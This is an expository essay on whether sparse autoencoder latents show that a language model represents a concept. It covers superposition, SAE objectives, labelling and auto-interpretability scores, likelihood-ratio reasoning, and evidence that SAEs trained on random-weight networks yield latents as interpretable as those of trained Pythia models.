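# Sparse Autoencoder Features as Evidence That a Model Represents a Concept

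## What sparse autoencoders compute and what "represented" means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It breaks each snapshot of that activity into a short list of active units, drawn from thousands or millions, and many of those units respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, legal language or a bug in code. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that by mid-2024 researchers could use SAEs to extract such units from models with billions of parameters.

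Researchers who find a unit for some concept often conclude that the model represents the concept. Those who study training sometimes also conclude that the model learned the concept when the unit first appeared. Researchers disagree about whether the unit supports either conclusion, and much of the disagreement is about what an SAE computes and what "represents" means.

### Activations and superposition

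A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, which later layers use and add to. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, this vector has 512 entries. A single entry or neuron in a language model rarely seems to stand for one thing, and most neurons respond to several unrelated things.

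The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the model itself tracks, and on this account each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a small network with five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of the inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

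Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is active at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It does little harm as long as features are seldom active together, and it is easier to avoid in larger spaces. Only n directions can be exactly perpendicular in a space of n dimensions, but the number that can be *almost* perpendicular grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

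If real models do store features in superposition, inspecting neurons one by one will not find them. But the sparsity that makes superposition workable also offers a way to recover the features. Because only a few are active at a time, an SAE can look for a set of directions such that every activation vector is a sum of just a few of them.

### From activation to latent

Training starts with a large collection of activation vectors, which researchers obtain by running the model over ordinary text. Write x for one of them. The first layer of the SAE, the encoder, computes

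z = f(Wx + b)

Each row of the matrix W holds the weights of one SAE unit, called a latent. The latent multiplies its weights by the entries of x, sums the products and adds its bias from b. Then f sets weak results to zero. Suppose x has two entries and a latent has weights (0.8, 0.6) and a bias of −1. On x = (2, 1), the result is 1.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 1.2, so the latent fires at strength 1.2. On x = (0.5, 0.5), the result is −0.3, which f sets to zero, so the latent doesn't fire.

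The second layer, the decoder, holds a direction d for every latent and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum, with a constant offset c:

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Latents that are inactive on a token add nothing to the rebuilt vector. The full set of latents in one trained SAE is its dictionary, and the average number of latents active on one token is its L0. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, leaving up to about a third unexplained by the dictionary. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that they were never active over a sample of ten million tokens.

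Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together so as to make a loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared error favors accurate reconstruction, the penalty favors few active features, and the constant λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error. An SAE could reduce the penalty without using fewer features by making every activation z tiny and every direction d very long. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, prevented this by fixing the length of the directions. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

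Neither term of the loss measures anything about concepts or about what the model's later layers do with x. Training selects for sparse descriptions of the vectors that occur on a particular body of text. It is a further hypothesis that the model itself uses those descriptions. Templeton and colleagues call the objective "only a proxy" for interpretability and admit that it is unclear what the ground truth would be. It therefore helps to distinguish a feature, which belongs to the model, from a latent, which belongs to the SAE and may or may not match a feature. Much of the literature uses the two words interchangeably.

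Four versions of the function f account for most published dictionaries. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, set them side by side:

- ReLU turns negative results into zero and relies on the penalty above for sparsity; the penalty also drags the surviving activations below their proper size.
- TopK keeps the k largest activations on each token and discards the rest, which makes the penalty unnecessary.
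- BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so that some tokens get more latents than others; after training, a fixed threshold takes over.
- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, and its penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their strengths.

The choice of activation function affects how an SAE behaves. Bussmann and colleagues found that one BatchTopK dictionary had a single active latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others, whereas TopK would have set the same number for every token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the 2024 paper on TopK, reports that at an L0 of 128, the same reconstruction error harmed the model's predictions less with TopK than with the other functions tested. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treated BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art. Crosscoders, SAEs trained jointly on several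 models or on several saved copies of one model, build on the same encoder and decoder.

### How a latent gets its name

The latents in a newly trained dictionary are identified only by number. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the latent fires most strongly. A person, or now more often a language model, writes a short description of what the passages have in common.

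The auto-interpretability score is a check on the description. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model receives the description and some further passages, and predicts how strongly the latent will fire on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. Here are their results for the first five latents in one dictionary, in the arbitrary order in which the latents happened to stand:

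| Description written by GPT-4 | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number "5", with weaker activation for personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

The "legal terms" label has a correlation of 0.19, which corresponds to less than 4% of the variance. Either legal terms explain little of the latent's activity, or the scoring model is poor at this kind of pattern, which also happens. These five latents come from an early layer of a small model, so they are not a basis for generalising. But they do show that a label can sound plausible, as all five do, and still score poorly, so plausibility alone doesn't establish what a latent represents.

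A label can also fit every passage where a latent fires even though the latent doesn't fire everywhere the label applies. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate roughly a thousand activations for each of four latents, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Strong activations nearly always fit the label, but the bridge latent also fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fired only on apostrophes but missed those in words such as "I'll" and "don't", where two other latents fired instead. A researcher who looked only at the passages where the first latent fired would have labelled it "apostrophes" and not seen the ones it missed.

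We can call a named concept present in a dictionary when a latent in that dictionary seems to match it. What we can conclude about the model from the concept's presence depends on what we want to know.

### Three senses of "represented"

A concept is *decodable* if one can read it from the model's activations. It is *encoded* if it has its own unit in the model, which under superposition means a direction and not necessarily a neuron. It is *used* if the model's later computation depends on it.

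New York City, which Templeton and colleagues mention in passing, can serve as an example. Suppose a model has one direction for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. A probe, which is a classifier trained on activations to predict a concept, can identify New York City by combining the two directions. The city is then decodable even though it has no direction of its own. If a second model does have a direction for the city, the city is also encoded in that model. Neither fact shows whether the model uses this information. To test that, researchers would have to remove the information while the model answers a question about, say, the subway, and see whether the answer changes.

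These senses are not successive levels, each requiring the one before. The later layers of the first model may well combine its two directions and rely on the result, in which case the model uses the city without encoding it. In the second model, later layers may not use the dedicated direction.

Other fields have had to make similar distinctions. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. In one of its examples, a rat is looking for food in a maze. The rat's brain may carry detailed information about the texture of the walls, in a form that a simple decoder could read, even though the texture doesn't affect where the rat turns. If the rat had a reason to climb out, the same information would become useful. The paper also points out that whether information is decodable depends on the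 decoder. The signals leaving the retina already contain the identity of the object in view, but a linear decoder can't extract it until the brain has processed them further.

There is experimental support for the gap between decodable and used. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, collect cases from both brains and machines. Experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from broad stretches of the human visual system, yet only some of those regions predict how people categorise it. Language models carry linguistic properties that their training task did not call for, and the accuracy of a probe is a poor guide to how much a property matters to the model's behaviour. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states the point as a proposition: a readout may recover a variable from a network whose output stays the same whatever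 value one forces on that variable. (In that paper "encoding" means only that the activations carry information about the variable, which is weaker than a unit of its own. The vocabulary is not settled.)

An accurately labeled latent almost directly implies that the concept is "decodable", because the encoder is itself a simple decoder that computes a weighted sum and applies a threshold. It is weaker evidence that the concept is "encoded". SAE latents are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity, as Hu and colleagues stress, and the dictionary may contain a latent because it made reconstruction more efficient. Showing that the concept is "used" requires an intervention. Cunningham and colleagues subtracted their apostrophe latent's contribution from the activations and found that the model's prediction of a following "s" fell more than any other prediction, as one would expect if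 the model relied on the latent. Templeton and colleagues forced the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the direction can change the output, but it is less direct evidence of what the direction does at ordinary strength on ordinary text.

### Presence as evidence

Neuroscientists have long made a similar inference, from activity in a brain region to the mental process behind it. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calculated the strength of this evidence for Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, part of the area was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19%) and 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5%). Activity there is therefore about 2.3 times as likely with language as without it.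 Someone who thought it 50% likely that language was involved should raise that to 69% after seeing the activity. By the convention Poldrack follows, a ratio between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 moderate, and above 10 strong.

The same arithmetic applies to a latent:

likelihood ratio = P(matching latent, if the concept is represented) ÷ P(matching latent, if it is not)

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. Two invented cases, with illustrative percentages, show how much the posterior odds depend on the ratio's denominator.

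Suppose a researcher searches a very large dictionary and accepts any latent whose label roughly fits the concept. The search succeeds for 95% of the concepts that the model represents, but also for 60% of those it does not. A success therefore has a likelihood ratio of 95/60, or about 1.6, and raises a 50% prior that the model represents the concept to 61%. A colleague who requires a close match and further checks succeeds for only 80% of the represented concepts, but for just 5% of the others. Her likelihood ratio is 16, about ten times as large, so a success raises the same prior to 94%.

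Most reports of a newly found latent don't estimate the false positive rate, so the reader cannot tell how strong the evidence is. Poldrack's ratio fell from 4.5 for a cube of brain 4 millimetres across to 1.7 for one 40 millimetres across. Searching a dictionary of millions of latents and wording labels loosely similarly make false positives more likely. The rate also depends on what "represented" means. A latent for New York City in a model that ignores the city is a true positive for "decodable" but a false positive for "used". The same latent can therefore be strong evidence that a concept is decodable and almost no evidence that the model uses it.

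Failing to find a latent for a concept is also weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. If searches for similar concepts succeed at the same rate, they fail for 40% of the concepts the model has and for at most 100% of those it lacks. The likelihood ratio for a failed search is then at least 0.4, so a failed search can lower a 50% prior that the model has the concept to no less than about 29%.

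Common concepts are more likely to have a latent, so failing to find one is stronger evidence that the model does not represent the concept. Chemical elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. From this pattern, Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need around a billion live latents to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million, so a search for such a concept would almost certainly have failed even if the model represented it.

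## Three views of what a dictionary feature shows

A latent that matches a concept is strong evidence that the model represents it only if latents seldom match concepts the model lacks. How often they do depends on where latents come from, and researchers have given three answers. The first is that an SAE recovers units the model uses. The second is that an SAE sorts activations in a useful way, but each latent it finds needs a separate check. The third and most sceptical is that the text and the SAE's objective can produce a convincing latent even if the model doesn't represent the concept, so finding one is weak evidence until researchers have ruled out those causes. Some researchers have held two of these views at once.

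### Latents as the model's own units

The case for recovery starts from superposition. If models store their features that way, an SAE should find them, and Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs in that hope. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) added in *Towards Monosemanticity* that a very powerful algorithm might find structure in the activations that the model cannot access. An SAE's encoder, however, is about as simple as one of the model's own layers, so the model can plausibly access whatever the encoder can.

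They tried the method on a very small language model, with a single layer and 512 neurons, and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activation vectors. They then examined four latents closely, for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing computer data as ordinary letters and digits). For each latent they set out to establish five claims:

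- it fires almost only in its context;
- it fires on most of that context;
- it changes the model's output in a fitting way;
- no single neuron does the same job;
- a similar latent turns up in a dictionary for a different model.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. The latent's strength correlated at 0.74 with a simple character-based test for Arabic. Like the apostrophe latent, it missed some cases, such as the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic latent fired instead. The neuron that tracked it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so anyone inspecting neurons one at a time would have missed this feature.

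The claim about output matters most for whether a latent is part of the model's own computation, because SAE training does not reward a direction for having sensible effects later in the model. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held a latent at a high value while the model wrote, the text matched the latent's label. They concluded that such latents are part of how the network functions and do not merely reflect the data.

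To test the last claim, Bricken and colleagues trained a second model on the same text from a different random starting point. The activations of the Arabic latent and its best match in the second model had a correlation of 0.91. The median across the whole dictionary was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The two Arabic latents' effects on token probabilities were much less correlated (0.23), which they attributed to noise among tokens that the model had already almost ruled out.

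The researchers admit that they cherry-picked the four latents because simple rules can identify Arabic or DNA. To see how typical the four were, one of them rated a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the approach to Claude 3 Sonnet and tested latents for specificity and influence on behaviour. One latent fired on a misspelled variable name in a Python program. It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme and on division by zero, but not on typos in English prose, which suggests it was not just a latent for Python bugs or for typos. When the team set it to a high value on correct code, the model reported an error that did not exist. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code,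 the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. Another latent fired on the name of a function if that function performed addition, even if it did so only by calling a second function. Activating this latent elsewhere made the model treat unrelated code as addition.

Results like these are hard to explain by surface patterns in text. The latent fired on the function name "bar" when the function added but not when it multiplied, so it was not responding to the name alone. The Golden Gate Bridge latent is stronger evidence because it fired on pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. The SAE could not have learned the link between the pictures and the words from that data, so the link must have come from the model.

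Both teams were cautious about what their evidence shows. Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought the agreement between models suggested that features exist beyond any one model. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, bias and bioweapons, but warned against reading too much into their "mere existence", since representing lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

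### A source of hypotheses

In 2025 a test at Google DeepMind moved some researchers who use the method towards a more modest view. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if latents match the concepts a model uses, a classifier that relies on a few latents should capture the essential concept and ignore incidental details of the training examples, so it should work well on unfamiliar data. The task was to detect prompts that ask for something harmful. Some prompts included a jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and the team held back certain jailbreaks for the final test.

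An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. The best single latent could not fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents fitted them but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The reason the latents failed is less clear. Harmful intent may not be a unit of the model, in which case the SAE worked as intended and the linear probe combined many other concepts. Or it may be a unit that the SAE missed. Smith and colleagues mention both possibilities without choosing between them. They found that a probe on the SAE's reconstructed vectors also fell short on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE was discarding some of the relevant information. They concluded that current SAEs are far from capturing a canonical set of true concepts, said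 it was unclear whether such a set exists, and moved the team to other work.

Their post started an argument about what the test had measured. Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used SAEs in his own work, objected that even a perfect dictionary might have lost. The experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that could be false even if the dictionary were faithful. Another commenter questioned the choice of concept. The dataset's labels follow a human definition of harm, but the model may have a slightly different one, and the SAE may have found that instead. A fairer test would measure whether latents predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses. Both objections weaken the case against recovery without providing evidence for it.

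Marks had never relied on SAEs to recover a model's true features. Another comment grouped SAEs with clustering algorithms, which make partial sense of a body of data, rather than with methods that would discover the "true representational directions" of a model. Marks agreed and said he had already been treating them that way. He thought the people with the most reason to change their minds were those who had hoped for an exhaustive and accurate account of a model's features as a route to safety.

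Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, propose uses for SAEs that build on this modest view. They observe that the method's failures occur when someone names a concept in advance, then uses the SAE to detect it or push it into the output. For example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The classifier on SAE latents did not outperform one on the model's raw activations, even with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data. SAEs are at a disadvantage in such comparisons because their reconstructions contain less information than the activations.

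A probe, however, needs labelled examples, so it cannot help a researcher who does not yet know which concept to look for. A dictionary supplies a list of candidates. A researcher who wonders why some headlines attract more clicks can check which latents predict clicks, and may find that one of them responds to surprise. Peng and colleagues call such a concept "unknown" because the researcher could not have named it beforehand as the answer, even though the idea of surprise is familiar.

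Smith and colleagues had one success of the same kind. Their latents exposed differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets, which a probe could have used to separate them without detecting harm. They confirmed this by looking at the prompts, then cleaned the data. But simpler tools may do as well here too. Kantamneni and colleagues also found SAEs promising for spotting spurious patterns and poor data, until they got similar results without them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team's informal account, reports that apparent advantages for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the team found a strong alternative.

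Success at discovery is weaker evidence that a model represents a concept than it may seem. If a latent for surprise predicts clicks, that shows something about headlines and their readers. The latent could predict clicks just as well if it reflected a cluster in the text that carried over into the model's activations but that the model never used. A hypothesis about the model, such as which concepts it uses to add two numbers, has to be tested on the model.

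### Data and method as rival explanations

Many latents behave as a feature would, and it is easy to conclude that a given latent is a feature under what critics call the strong feature hypothesis. The weak version holds that networks represent many things as directions, and there is a good deal of evidence for it. The strong version adds that networks represent *everything* this way, and it usually comes with the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that a person could state. If both were true, a large enough dictionary would completely describe the model.

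There are several reasons to doubt the strong hypothesis. A chess program may prefer a move because a deep search found it better, in which case there may be no direction that represents the reasons. A computation may need an internal counter, which could have its own direction but correspond to nothing in the text. Even a good label can omit most of the explanation. The label "Arabic" might be given to a latent that merely detects the alphabet or to one that is sensitive to Arabic grammar. Any plan to certify a model as safe by checking its features one at a time depends on the strong hypothesis, though perhaps nobody holds it outright. A claim about a single latent needs only the weak version and good evidence about that latent.

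Good evidence is hard to get because the sparsity penalty can lead an SAE to learn latents that don't match the model's own directions. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape, all perpendicular unit vectors. A red circle is then the sum of two directions. An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs it exactly, using two latents at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. An SAE with nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, also reconstructs it exactly, but uses a single latent at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The SAE with nine latents therefore has the lower loss, although the model has only six directions.

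A well-known thought experiment makes the same point on a larger scale. In it, a model draws animals on request. Its early layers convert each request into fifty numbers for "furriness", size, length of tail and so on. Its later layers draw from those numbers and have no variable for any species. An SAE is then trained on the later layers while people ask for many different animals. Describing each animal by the fifty variables would keep many latents active at once, while having one latent per species would need only one. The dictionary therefore has latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe". Yet setting the fifty numbers by hand to suit a unicorn would produce a drawing of a unicorn, even if the training data had contained none.

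The giraffe latent would also do well on the tests that Bricken and colleagues used. It would fire for giraffes and little else. Removing it would spoil drawings of giraffes, and adding it to another request would move the fifty numbers towards a giraffe's values, so the model would draw something like a giraffe. A second model trained on the same data would probably yield a giraffe latent too. These results would show that the later layers respond to the giraffe direction, but not that "giraffe" is one of the variables they compute with. Testing that would require changing furriness alone and checking whether the drawing changes as the fifty-variable account predicts.

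Defenders of SAEs reply that a language model is not much like the drawing model. It has a vast number of tasks but works on roughly one at a time. A single set of variables for animal sizes, Latin grammar and program syntax would need far more coordinates than the model has, and would waste most of them, so there is real sparsity for an SAE to find. A dictionary of limited size also can't give each of a thousand animals its own latent, and may do better with fifty latents that fire together. These are fair reasons to expect an SAE to separate tasks, but weaker reasons to trust the latents within a task, particularly a common one, in a dictionary with millions of spare latents.

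Even without this bias, the text might be responsible for a latent. Heimersheim, in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, asks that features be a property of the model and not of the dataset. Suppose researchers train a model on a large corpus from which they have removed Wikipedia, and then train an SAE on its activations over text that includes Wikipedia. Heimersheim expects the SAE to find latents for Wikipedia's citation syntax or its objective style, because they help to compress the activations. But the model never met Wikipedia in training and cannot have set aside a direction for it. (Such a latent would still show that Wikipedia's style is decodable. It would be a false positive for "encoded".)

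This kind of mistake could matter in practice. An SAE might find a latent that fits "strategic deception" when a model plays the strategy games Risk and Civilization, even though the model has no such feature. The model's deceptions may come from a broader feature for power dynamics, and their activations may happen to lie along one direction in those games. Anyone who used the latent to detect deception would then miss deception that came from the same broader feature in other settings.

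Heimersheim proposes testing latents by mixing five real ones with five invented ones that have similar properties, then trying to tell them apart without the dataset. This is possible in toy models of superposition because the weights visibly line up with the features. Heimersheim is worried, but not confident, that the latents of language models would fail this test.

### Where the views part

Researchers can use random networks to test whether text alone can produce a convincing latent. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a latent that matches a concept there is not evidence of learning. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their small model and found many latents for single tokens but few others that made sense. They concluded that training adds structure beyond what the text supplies. If random networks yielded latents as good as those of trained ones, the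 argument from presence would fail, but the use of SAEs only to suggest hypotheses would be much less affected.

The views differ more sharply on how much the choice of dictionary should matter. If latents are the model's units, two dictionaries for the same activations should largely agree, even if they differ in size or random initialization. A researcher looking for hypotheses can accept disagreement, since two ways of sorting the same data can both be useful. A sceptic takes disagreement to mean that part of the result came from the method. Even agreement would not show that latents are the model's units, because two SAEs with the same objective may share a bias, as they would in the giraffe example.

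Labels are a problem on all three views, because even a latent that matches a real feature supports the wrong claim if its label is wrong. Templeton and colleagues had to test their latent on three programming languages and some English prose before they could label it "code error" rather than "Python bug" or "typo". Researchers test few of the millions of latents in a large dictionary this thoroughly.

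The difference between these views matters more when researchers study changes over training, because they also infer when the model learned a concept. If latents are the model's units, the first saved copy of the model in which a latent appears gives a reasonable estimate of that time. But in Heimersheim's example, the Wikipedia latents would appear as soon as someone added Wikipedia to the SAE's training text, even if the model hadn't changed. A researcher who trains a new SAE for each copy has to keep the text and settings fixed, and still has to show that the model changed and not just the dictionary.

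## Features found in networks with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it can serve as a null model. If an SAE trained on its activations has a latent for a concept, that latent must come from the text, the architecture or the SAE. The fraction of searches that find such latents therefore estimates the false positive rate for claims that a model has learned a concept.

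In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared latents from trained and random networks across a family of language models. They found that a language model could describe the two kinds of latents about equally well on average, especially for the larger models in the family.

### Five versions of each model

The models came from Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also published copies saved during training. Heap and colleagues used five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and prepared five versions of each:

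- the trained model;
- a re-randomized model, in which random numbers replace all the weights, but each weight matrix keeps the mean and variance it had after training;
- a second re-randomized model, which keeps the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input, and their counterparts at the output) and randomizes the rest;
- the step-0 model, with the weights Pythia had before its first training step;
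- a control, which is the trained model with noise as its input: each time a token occurs, a fresh random vector replaces its embedding.

Training changes both the overall size of a network's weights and their arrangement. The re-randomized models preserve only the size, so weight size alone can't explain a difference between them and the trained model. The control tests whether the score can be low at all. It keeps the trained weights but gives the word "hand" a different vector each time it appears, so no latent can respond to the word consistently.

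For each version, the team trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries (32,768 for Pythia-70M), with 32 active per token. The team trained an SAE at every layer of the smallest models and at every fourth layer of the largest.

The team then drew 100 latents at random from each dictionary. They used Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, to write a description of each latent and then to perform a test called fuzzing. In fuzzing, the model receives passages with some tokens marked and predicts from the description whether the latent fired on those tokens. The score is an AUROC, the probability that a correctly marked example gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

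### How the networks scored

For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained model and all three random models overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The scores also did not distinguish trained from random networks at 410 million parameters. At 70 million, the random networks scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Scores rose with model size for every version except the control.

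The averages for each size appear only as graphs, but an appendix gives individual scores for 16 latents from each version of Pythia-6.9B, two drawn at random from each of eight layers. The table below shows the averages of those scores. The last two columns show token entropy, a measure of how many different tokens a latent responds to.

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | AUROC, layers 0–12 | AUROC, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
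|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomized, trained embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings included | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Over all 16 latents, the trained model averages 0.85 and the random networks average between 0.84 and 0.87. The standard error of the trained model's average is about 0.03, so these differences are too small to be meaningful. In the later layers the random networks seem, if anything, to score higher, though each cell of the table is based on only eight latents.

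It is unclear why the gap narrows with model size. Heap and colleagues speculate that scores rise because larger models get larger dictionaries, whose latents are more specific and so easier to describe. Their checks give this little support. Changing the dictionary size eightfold made little difference to scores on Pythia-160M. On Pythia-1B, they tried an SAE with twice as many latents as entries in the activation vector and four latents active at a time. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard SAE, but its latents scored about as well. The score is therefore insensitive to how much of the activations a dictionary captures or whether the network has learned anything.

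SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random networks about as accurately as those of trained ones, and often did far worse on the control. The re-randomized models resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 model did, perhaps because their weights matched the trained model's in size. The pattern held when the team trained SAEs for two of the models on ten times as much text.

One standard measure of an SAE is how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. The result is meaningless for a random network, which predicts badly with either set of activations, so this measure could not be used to compare random and trained networks. It was also the only measure in the set that depended on what the model does with its activations.

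### Why random networks yield latents with labels

Many of the latents in the random networks respond to a single token. In the fully re-randomized model, a latent at layer 24 fires on "vegetables" and scores 0.96. In the model that keeps its trained embeddings, a latent at layer 28 fires on the ampersand and scores a perfect 1.

Other latents have labels that suggest something less trivial. One at layer 12 of the same network is described as "References to physical body parts or objects held in the hand" and scores 0.92. Most of its top examples contain the phrase "on the other hand". The latent responds to the token "hand" regardless of its meaning, and the language model that wrote the description added the reference to body parts. A researcher looking for a concept of the human body could easily have counted this latent as a success.

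Such latents are less surprising given the network's input. The input is already sparse, because only one of tens of thousands of possible tokens is present at each position in a text. Each token also has a fixed vector. Even if these vectors are random, they are easy to tell apart, because random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another. The question is whether a series of random layers preserves this structure.

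Heap and colleagues start with the simplest case, in which a layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Suppose the input is a sum of a few active features, each with a strength z and a direction d:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + … + zₙ(Wdₙ)

The directions have changed, but each feature keeps its strength, so a feature that was inactive on a token is still inactive. The output is therefore still a sparse sum, and an SAE can search for the new directions as it would have for the old ones. The paper also adds a little random noise to x, which takes a different form in the output, but the argument still holds.

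Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which could destroy the pattern. The team tested this with three sparse features compressed into two dimensions. When plotted, the data formed arms, with most points close to the direction of a single feature. The arms remained after the data passed through a small random network with a nonlinear step, and fewer points lay between them, so the network had apparently made the data look more like a set of separate features.

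A larger test used 256-dimensional vectors built from 512 features, with about five active at a time. An SAE trained on these vectors recovered the original directions almost perfectly, provided the sparsity penalty was neither too weak nor too strong. After a random network had transformed the vectors, there were no true directions available for comparison, so the team measured how sparsely an SAE could describe the transformed vectors at a given accuracy. They did the same for random noise with the same mean and spread.

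Before passing through the random network, the structured data had a much sparser description than the noise. Afterwards the difference was small, because the outputs were fairly sparse for both inputs. Word vectors computed from real text showed a smaller advantage over noise than the artificial data did, and they too became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network.

Random networks may therefore preserve the sparsity of text, add some of their own, or both. Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in language models. Preservation better explains the labels, though, because there is no reason to expect sparsity that a network creates from noise to line up with words. In the control, where noise replaced the embeddings, descriptions did no better than chance. But the control used trained weights, so it did not directly test a random network with noise as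 its input.

### Token entropy

If random layers mostly pass on the identity of the token, their latents should respond to particular tokens and little else. To measure this, Heap and colleagues took the passages on which a latent fired most strongly and calculated the share p of its total activation that fell on each distinct token. The entropy of these shares is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

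A latent that fires only on "vegetables" has one share, equal to 1, and an entropy of 0. A latent that divides its activation equally among four tokens has an entropy of log 4, and one that spreads it over more tokens has a higher value still. (The published values for single latents run from 0 to 0.74, so the team presumably rescaled them.)

Entropy does distinguish the trained model from the random networks. It rises from layer to layer in the trained model, as one would expect if later layers represent things that many different words can express, but stays low throughout the random networks. The sample from Pythia-6.9B shows the same pattern, and the trained model's average rises from 0.14 in the earlier layers to 0.52 in the later ones.

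High entropy together with an accurate description is a sign of an abstract concept. High entropy alone is not enough, because the control's latents have it too, firing on all sorts of tokens for no identifiable reason. In random networks, the more tokens a latent responded to, the less accurate its description tended to be. The trained network also had latents that responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. One at layer 16, for example, fires on numbers in European street addresses, with an entropy of 0.41 and a score of 0.96.

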